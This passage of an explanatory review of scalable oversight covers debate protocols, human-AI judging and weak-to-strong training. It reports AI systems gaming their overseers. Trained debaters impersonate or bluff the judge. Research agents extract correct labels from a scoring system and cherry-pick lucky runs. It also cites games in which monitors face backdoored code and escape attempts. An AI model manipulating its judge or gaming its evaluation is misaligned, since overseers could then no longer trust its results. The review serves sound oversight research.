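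Using a critic from another company may help only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal signals, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the signals, that share rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate critic matters more, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also make more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend as models became more capable. Even a different kind of AI judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised scoring model.

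Some errors that models share can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. Catching it requires a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, such as running a program to see whether it works or waiting to see whether a weather forecast was right.

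### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

A critic may also fail to report a flaw it can detect. Saunders and colleagues found that their models could sometimes recognise a bad summary without writing a useful critique of it, and they saw no clear sign that the gap between these two abilities was closing in larger models. People could use the model's yes-or-no verdict to decide which work to examine most closely, but they would have to find the flaw themselves.

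Today's critics are much better, but it is hard to tell whether the gap has closed. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that OpenAI's reviewer is too lenient with code from the same underlying model. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by the coding agent. Programmers acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. The company takes this as a sign that the reviewer still works on AI-written code, but acknowledges that it has no clean measurement. These figures cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they would not reveal a type of flaw that it never mentions.

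### Dividing the judging between people and AI

People can still improve on an AI's judgments if they are right where it is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 factual sentences written by its Gemini models. An AI checker that searched the web judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people.

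The AI checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. They gave people the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these, while the majority verdict among people was right on 71.3%. Using the human verdicts there and the AI's everywhere else raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could see the web evidence the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Showing the verdict along with the AI's reasoning or confidence helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong.

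The best way to divide the work between people and the AI changed as people improved. In a later round, raters with more practice scored 82.7% on the full set without help, and the web evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate on the difficult sentences than they were alone.

Sending people only the doubtful cases also limits what they can catch. The reported accuracies imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. No human verdict could correct those, so even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%. To find such mistakes, an overseer would also have to check a random sample of the cases where the AI is confident.

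## Does debate between AI systems help a weaker judge?

A person reading an AI critic's complaint may not be able to tell whether it is fair. Debate gives the critic an opponent that can respond. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge, and training rewards the one the judge prefers, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train systems whose work people can't judge directly.

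### From a broad dispute to one checkable claim

In the debate game, two systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so neither system gains by covering for the other. The two can be copies of a single model, which improves by playing against itself as Go programs do. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

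Suppose the forecasting engineer asks two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, whether the agent's new cloud method is as accurate as the old one. Alice says yes and Bob says no. Alice cites 300 test days on which the two methods did equally well. Bob replies that none of those days had a thunderstorm, which is when farmers most need a good forecast. Alice says there was one on 14 March, and Bob says the weather station recorded no thunder that day. The engineer can't judge the cloud physics, but she can check the station's log for that day.

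One log entry can settle the dispute only if both debaters have used their best arguments. If Alice knew of a clearer example of a stormy day, she should have cited it. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater who drops one argument for another loses, so both have a reason to start with their best. A debater also wins by refuting a single point, even if the opponent has made five. A debate can therefore stay short, because it follows one line of argument instead of the hundreds in a full review.

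### What perfect debaters could settle

To see how far this could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single adviser offers evidence x about a question q, the answer is yes when:

there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts

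This describes NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. In a debate, Alice chooses the first statement, Bob the second and so on, and the answer is yes when:

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) accepts

With perfect play and a polynomial number of turns, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who would win a board game of limited length if both sides played perfectly. Most experts believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

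Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She must then say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong figure. Alice splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

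The judge may not have to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one that is wrong. If the calculation has s elementary yes-or-no steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a million steps that is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step and three give its result and two inputs.

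These results leave out most of what makes human debates difficult. They assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, and that the judge never makes a mistake about the final claim. Irving and colleagues called the theory an analogy and listed reasons why people might fall short of H. People may believe what they want to hear or lose track of a long exchange. They may also need to weigh many weak pieces of evidence together, which is hard to do in a debate that follows only one of them.

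### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debaters with limited computing power face the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion and neither debater can find the error in it, though both know there is one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice claims it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into, say, 1,000 ranges and says none of them contains a factor. Bob knows this is false, but to say which range contains a factor, he would have to find one, which is so hard that a common form of encryption relies on the difficulty. If he guesses, he will almost certainly pick a range where Alice is right.

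The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because an honest one may look the same as a dishonest one. In both cases, one debater says every step holds, the other says there must be an error somewhere, and the step they examine turns out to be correct. In earlier experiments, people debating physics questions came up with the tactic on their own. The tactic also threatens iterated amplification, because a model can split a question into parts that it has no way of answering.

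### Protocols that resist obfuscation

One remedy is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that people could check. She could not do this for the huge number, because there are too many possible factors to rule out one by one. When she can, Bob can search the whole argument for an error, and the judge checks only the step Bob picks. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that the number of human judgements can then stay constant however long the argument is. The honest debater needs only polynomial computing power, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a long legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions, a human rater might have to read only a few sentences.

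Doubly-efficient debate assumes that the system can express its reasons as an argument that people would accept after checking every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this argument can be impossibly long even when the system's own reasoning is short. For example, a model that has learned to recognise a type of cloud from millions of satellite images may be unable to justify its answer in a written argument of manageable length.

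Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, lets Alice keep splitting her claim, but Bob only has to estimate the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. Her reward grows with his error. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, he will be off by about one point. She therefore gains little from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

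This protocol assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subquestion in her argument correctly, and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts rarely overturn the whole. An argument has stability ρ if a probability of error of at most ε in each part means a probability of error of at most ρ × ε in the conclusion. For example, if the question is whether most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4. A 1% chance of error in each study then means at most a 4% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

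The protocol rejects honest arguments that aren't stable, so it errs on the side of refusing good work. Each split also has to produce only a few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's computing grows about eightfold with each extra one. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to pursue. Suppose she says that two thirds of the papers on a subject support her, when fewer than half do. She must have miscounted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she cites, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her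 by checking one of her cited papers at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, one miscounted paper could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules therefore forbid that argument even if her count is correct.

With three levels of such splits, Bob's chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. About 190 debates would give him a 95% chance. Checking everything would mean examining 99³ claims, or about 970,000. Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does, while the 2025 protocol guaranteed this only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better without information about how people make their judgements.

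These protocols exclude some important arguments because a single error can overturn them. One wrong step ruins a long mathematical proof, but a checker such as Lean can handle that case. A safety review in which all fifty parts must hold is just as sensitive to a single error, and no program can check it.

### What the experiments found

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate, few AI systems were better than people at tasks worth debating. They suggested giving the debaters information that the judge couldn't see, so that greater knowledge would stand in for better reasoning. In their test, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. An honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels.

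Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested human judges and debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Debaters argued over questions about science fiction stories that the judge could not read, and could show the judge short, certified quotations. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which one debater argues for an assigned answer, wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters on the same kind of question. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images.

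In a later study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 507 people and several AI models on little-known developments in science and technology. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model at Google DeepMind.

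| Study | Judge | Task | Debaters' advantage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Image program | Handwritten digits | Hidden image | 59.4% with random pixels, 88.9% with debate |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Stories, with human debaters | Hidden text | 74% with consultancy, 84% with debate |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Stories, with AI debaters | Hidden text | 60% alone, 78% with consultancy, 88% with debate |
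| Khan and colleagues | AI models | Stories, with AI debaters | Hidden text | 48% alone, 54% with consultancy, 76% with debate |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | Weaker AI models | Mathematics, coding, logic, images | Mostly better reasoning | Debate beat consultancy but not consistently the judge alone |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | COVID-19 claims | Wider knowledge | Up 6.9% with debate, down 1.3% with consultancy |
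| Carro and colleagues | People | Science and technology | Wider knowledge | 41.3% before debate, 57.6% after; 51.3% before consultancy, 48.8% after |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Science and technology | Wider knowledge | 85% before debate, 90% after |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Science and technology | Wider knowledge | 85% before debate, 79% after |
| Kenton and colleagues | Weaker AI model | Training on mathematics | Better reasoning | Trained model: 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate |

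Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. The consultant is wrong half the time by design, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%, and the AI judges in Khan and colleagues' study scored only 54% under consultancy. A judge who always believed a real assistant that was right 90% of the time would score 90%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* acknowledges that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. The comparison still has some practical relevance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

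Carro and colleagues' human judges started below 50% on questions with two options because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic. The 57.6% they reached is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the percentages imply a group of about 92 people, too few to rule out chance. The researchers report that the benefit carried over to related questions, on which accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own statistical test found no evidence of this. Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs without making people reliable judges.

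### Why a hidden text makes debate look better

A quotation is evidence that the judge can use without any special skill. In Khan and colleagues' study, software compared each quotation with the story and marked the genuine ones, and the judge was told to trust only those. If a misleading passage seemed to support the wrong answer, the other debater could quote the lines around it. Once the judge has seen the right passages, the debaters lose much of their advantage. Irving and colleagues recognised how much debate depends on access to evidence, since nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed.

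When the debaters' only advantage is better reasoning, they have no hidden passage to show the judge. She already has the whole problem and still has to decide which of two difficult arguments is sound. She may also be able to solve some problems alone, which leaves less room for debate to improve her accuracy and more room for a persuasive mistake to lower it. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges began with close to even odds in 91% of debates. In Carro and colleagues' study, the AI judges were about 85% accurate before debate, which raised one model's accuracy and apparently lowered another's, although that fall could have been chance.

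*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested weaker AI judges on problems with checkable answers. According to Kenton and colleagues, it found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A much more capable critic would meet that condition but would still have to make its reasons clear to the judge.

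The 88% accuracy of Khan and colleagues' human judges is therefore a poor guide to how well debate would work for the forecasting firm. The engineer can already read the whole cloud finding. Debate helps her if it leads to a fact she can look up, such as whether there was thunder on 14 March. If the dispute comes down to how ice crystals form, the debate may not help her settle it.

### Is the truth easier to defend?

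Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Khan and colleagues tested this claim in a tournament between AI debaters of varying persuasiveness. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall. But consultants had no opponent, and making them more persuasive helped those arguing for the wrong answer more, and the judge's accuracy fell.

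Debate may help a judge more than consultancy does as the participants become more skilled. In Michael and colleagues' study with human debaters, 52% of the judges' mistakes in consultancies came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would presumably do better. In debates, 46% of mistakes came from the honest debater missing an argument or a piece of evidence, which would happen less often with a more skilled debater. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, however, debate worked no better than consultancy. The researchers thought GPT-4 might not have been good enough at either arguing or deceiving.

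Debate may favour the truth partly because it favours whatever the models already believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they had held beforehand. It also points out that a debater assigned the true answer need not believe it. If a model has learned a false theory of cloud formation from its training data, two copies of it would share the mistake, and each might defend that theory better than the truth.

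Judges have biases that a debater can exploit. The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' study favoured longer arguments and were influenced by the order of the arguments, so the researchers limited the length and ran each debate in both orders. Michael and colleagues' human judges were overconfident when they felt most certain, and a third of their mistakes came when they ended the session before the debaters could respond to their final reasoning. In Carro and colleagues' study, combining people's judgments in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges' judgments produced a significant gain.

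Discussion among judges can make things worse. Carro and colleagues had panels of three to seven judges talk over their verdicts. In panels made up of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when those who were right had been more confident. More varied panels showed the reverse. (Researchers also use "debate" for a cooperative method in which several models discuss a question and then vote. That method has no separate judge, so its results say little about oversight.)

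### Using debate to train a model

Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a model, as Irving and colleagues had intended. One Gemini model learned to play both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, who argued that her solutions were wrong. A weaker model judged each answer eight times. Alice's reward was the fraction of those judgments in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining fraction. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

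Without Bob, Alice learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her reward kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without Bob. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who lack correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

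Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though that leaves little room to explain a subtle error. When they made the judge weaker, Bob easily swayed it by inventing quotations and putting false accusations in capital letters. Giving Alice a chance to reply recovered most of the lost accuracy.

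In another test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether or not Alice was right. Bob improved slowly, although a version trained only to classify Alice's answers learned to do so accurately. This weakens the claim that lies are easy to refute, because a debater can identify a wrong answer and still fail to persuade a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues think that, with present models and protocols, debate training will teach debaters to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them. A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues also found that debate training improved accuracy in mathematics while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

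### A safety case, and use in practice

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might produce false results. Their argument rests on four claims: training has made the agent good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and its job can tolerate some errors.

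The link between winning debates and honesty is the hardest of these to support. The theory establishes it only when people can check the arguments in full or the arguments are stable, and when the judge's errors are not systematic. In the training experiment, Bob won debates by writing at length and bluffing. The argument also applies only where some errors are tolerable. The forecasting firm might accept an agent that is occasionally wrong about test results if it can rerun the tests, but not one whose single false report could cause serious harm.

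No leading laboratory is known to use debate in production. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of one using scalable oversight protocols of this kind. The closest known example is in mathematics, where Li and colleagues describe large-scale training in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the critique. Some companies may use debate privately, since they don't publish everything about how they train their models.

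## How far can a weak supervisor train or check a stronger system?

Researchers designed critiques, debate and methods for splitting a question into smaller ones to improve an overseer's verdicts. They have also studied how much a strong model can learn when many of the verdicts are still wrong. Suppose the forecasting engineer labels 10,000 satellite images as stormy or calm and gets a fifth of them wrong. A model trained on her labels might reproduce her mistakes. But if it has already learned a lot about clouds, it might learn the distinction she was trying to make and label images more accurately than she does.

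### Training on a weaker model's labels

Nobody can run this test with a system that outperforms every expert, because nobody would have the correct answers to score it with. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore used a small AI model in place of the person. Their experiment at OpenAI had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task, then use it to label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
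2. Train a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could have achieved.

Weak-to-strong generalization means that the student performs better than the weaker supervisor whose labels trained it. Burns and colleagues measured it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

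Suppose the small model gets 60% of the test images right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 85%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (85 − 60), or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. The measure becomes unreliable when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. If they are two points apart, a one-point error in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

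The largest model in the experiment was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest, and its initial training had used about ten million times as much computing as the smallest model's. On 22 sets of questions about language, ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor and student were close in size, but they recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors.

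The third task was reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training on human feedback depends on reward models, so Burns and colleagues concluded that it would probably work poorly for models that outperform people.

One method improved some of these results by rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made little difference or did harm on some tasks, and no method worked well in every setting.

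### Teaching a skill or bringing it out

A weak supervisor can't easily teach a skill it lacks. Burns and colleagues suggest that the supervisor's labels mainly show the stronger model which of its existing abilities to use. Awano and Suzuki (2026) proved in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this can happen in a simple kind of neural network. For *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of snapshots of open language models, saved at different points in their initial training on text. Only the later snapshots outperformed their supervisors.

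A high PGR may have little to do with the supervisor if the student already has the skill. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to label general-knowledge questions for one with 14 billion. The small model scored 52.6%. The large one scored 86.0% after training on its labels and 87.0% after training on correct ones, for a PGR of 0.97. But the large model had scored 79.4% before this training, which is already a PGR of 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement from the student's own starting score, and by that measure the weak labels produced 87% of the improvement that correct labels did.

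Supervisors seem to add some knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. Before training, the students averaged 75.1%, below the 79.2% of the smaller supervisors, which had already been trained for the tasks. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students to 82.5%, while training on correct labels raised them to 86.3%, which gives a PGR of about 0.46.

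The researchers then looked at test questions that either the supervisor or the copy of the student trained on correct labels got right, but not both. The student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that only the copy got right, which shows that it used knowledge the supervisor lacked. It also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that only the supervisor got right, which suggests that it had learned something from the supervisor. Students also gained more when they and their supervisors made different mistakes. The same may hold for people who know things that a more accurate system doesn't.

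The experiments may be easier than the problem they stand in for. Language models learn from human writing, which probably contains the answers to many of the test questions or to similar ones. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. A superhuman system would have knowledge that nobody has written down, and a weak supervisor may find that harder to bring out. One experiment was an encouraging exception. An old image classifier supervised newer vision models that had never seen a labelled image, and they still became much more accurate than the classifier.

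### Which mistakes the student copies

A student that fitted every label perfectly would copy every mistake and have a PGR of zero. In Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling tests, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen all the labels once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that fitting the weak labels as closely as possible limits how far a student can surpass its supervisor. Stopping training early would help, but choosing when to stop requires correct answers, as it does in debate training.

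The pattern of mistakes matters as much as their number. If the engineer's 2,000 wrong labels are scattered at random, most images of any kind still have the right label, so a student that learns the general pattern will correct the rest. If instead she has labelled every night-time storm as calm, her labels contain a simple false rule, which the student can learn as easily as the correct one.

Larger student models in the OpenAI experiments copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard to predict. Human mistakes may be easier to copy, because language models become good at predicting what people think. A model trained on human verdicts could learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the best answer it has. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be too optimistic for this reason.

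*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a remedy for habits, such as flattery, that models easily learn from flawed verdicts. Developers train a model with a description of the evaluator whose verdicts it learns from, then give it a description of an ideal evaluator when people use it. But to write a useful description of the real evaluator, someone has to know what that evaluator gets wrong.

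Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a supervisor is worth learning from. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves this for a simple class of students, for which training on a mixture of labels gives the same result as mixing separately trained students. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The student does better when it can't represent the supervisors' largest errors, because it then filters them out.

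Li and Cai also construct two situations that can't be told apart without correct answers, even with unlimited unlabelled examples. The student ends up better than a given supervisor in one and worse in the other. This limits methods such as the one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), in which the student learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one that was, but this isn't guaranteed.

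A modest number of correct answers can help a weak model train a stronger one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used questions with known answers to train a small network to predict, from a weak model's internal signals, whether each of the model's labels was right. They then trained the student only on the labels that this filter rated most likely to be right. On a hard mathematics contest, the weak model scored about 4%. Training on its filtered labels raised a student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%, compared with 27.4% for training on correct labels. The filter worked on new collections of similar questions but became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. The forecasting engineer could train such a filter on past storms that weather stations had recorded, but not on a kind of question that nobody has yet been able to answer.

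### Nine AI agents work on the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents running on its own model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment. Each agent had its own workspace and shared results and code with the others through a common forum. The agents had to find training methods that raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) between two small open models, a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task on which OpenAI's student models had done worst.

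Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison shows that agents can do a lot of useful research cheaply, but the conditions were unequal. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also adapting published methods, while the agents could try anything.

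Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the labels that the supervisor was most confident about, then more gently on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another reached 0.75 by keeping only examples whose labels fitted the similarities between examples in the student's internal representations. Agents did best when each had a different, deliberately vague starting idea. Without one, they quickly settled on the same few approaches, although they still reached almost three times the human result. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a quick test of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

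The 0.97 figure probably overstates how well the winning method works. Agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the score each time, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. The researchers therefore tried the two most promising methods on mathematics and programming tasks, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods themselves.

| Test | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
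| Chatbot preferences | PGR of 0.97 | Not stated |
| Checking mathematics | PGR of 0.94 | PGR of 0.75 |
| Checking code | PGR of 0.47 | Worse than the weak supervisor |

The code result was still about twice what people had achieved. The second method failed on code because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer there.

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger commercial model, using its normal training system. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. They think it failed because the larger model's first impressions of the answers were too weak a signal to correct the labels. However, they tried only one simple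 way of obtaining those impressions. The agents' methods suited two particular small models, and nobody has yet shown that they improve a leading one.

### Agents that gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and told the student to choose that answer. On the programming task, agents ran the code against tests and read off the result. They also worked out which AI model had probably written each program and which models tended to write correct ones.

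Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system. They submitted a full set of predictions, changed one and submitted the set again. The change in score showed whether the old or new prediction was right. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Other agents tried many random starting points for training, kept the luckiest result and built on it.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected the hacks and disqualified the entries, so they do not invalidate the main result. But the researchers could recognise a hack because they had the correct labels, understood the task and could read the agents' code.

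Those conditions matter more when the research is about oversight. An agent that games a test of weather forecasts leaves the firm with a bad forecasting method, but if it games a test of oversight methods, the firm may use the winning method to supervise every later system, including the ones that might have revealed the mistake. PGR also can't be calculated without correct answers, so researchers can use it only on practice problems that people have already solved. It can't show whether a method that works on those problems will also work on tasks beyond human ability.

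Anthropic expects evaluation to replace ideas as the main bottleneck in this kind of research. That fits the experience of Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. This difference makes delegation worthwhile for now, but the researchers expect it to narrow if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then produce methods that people cannot follow.

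In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved from practice problems to faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery. They had agents propose training methods and data for ten faults that public benchmarks can measure. The best methods significantly reduced each targeted fault while largely preserving the model's general abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that these tests are only stand-ins for misbehaviour in real use. It also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

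### Oversight as a contest of skill

A weaker system can also check a stronger one without training it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat this as a contest between an overseer and a system that is trying to get past it. They give both sides Elo ratings, the kind chess players use. If the overseen system's rating is D points higher than the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is:

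1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a 200-point disadvantage gives 24% and a 400-point disadvantage gives 9%.

General ability doesn't translate directly into skill at oversight, so Engels and colleagues give each model a general rating and a separate rating for each role in each game. In their formula, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises steadily with general ability and levels off once the model plays perfectly. For example, two players who have mastered noughts and crosses will always draw, even if one is much more intelligent.

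The researchers tested up to 14 language models in four games, then estimated how often overseers would succeed against systems 400 points above them in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side of an argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program on purpose | 10.0% |
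| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The debate figure is much higher than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. All four figures are extrapolations to a 400-point gap, because the models' general ratings, which come from people's votes on chatbot answers, were at most 274 points apart. The fitted lines are better evidence that oversight usually gets harder as the gap widens than they are for any particular percentage.

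### Chains of overseers

People could use a trusted model to check a slightly stronger one, then use that model to check the next, instead of having the first model check a much stronger one directly. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. A longer chain makes each step easier but adds more chances to fail, since every step must succeed.

In the simplest version of their model, general ability improves both sides' play equally. If the total gap in general ability is g, the chain has n equal steps, and overseers have an advantage of a points over systems of the same general ability, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is:

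[1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))]^n

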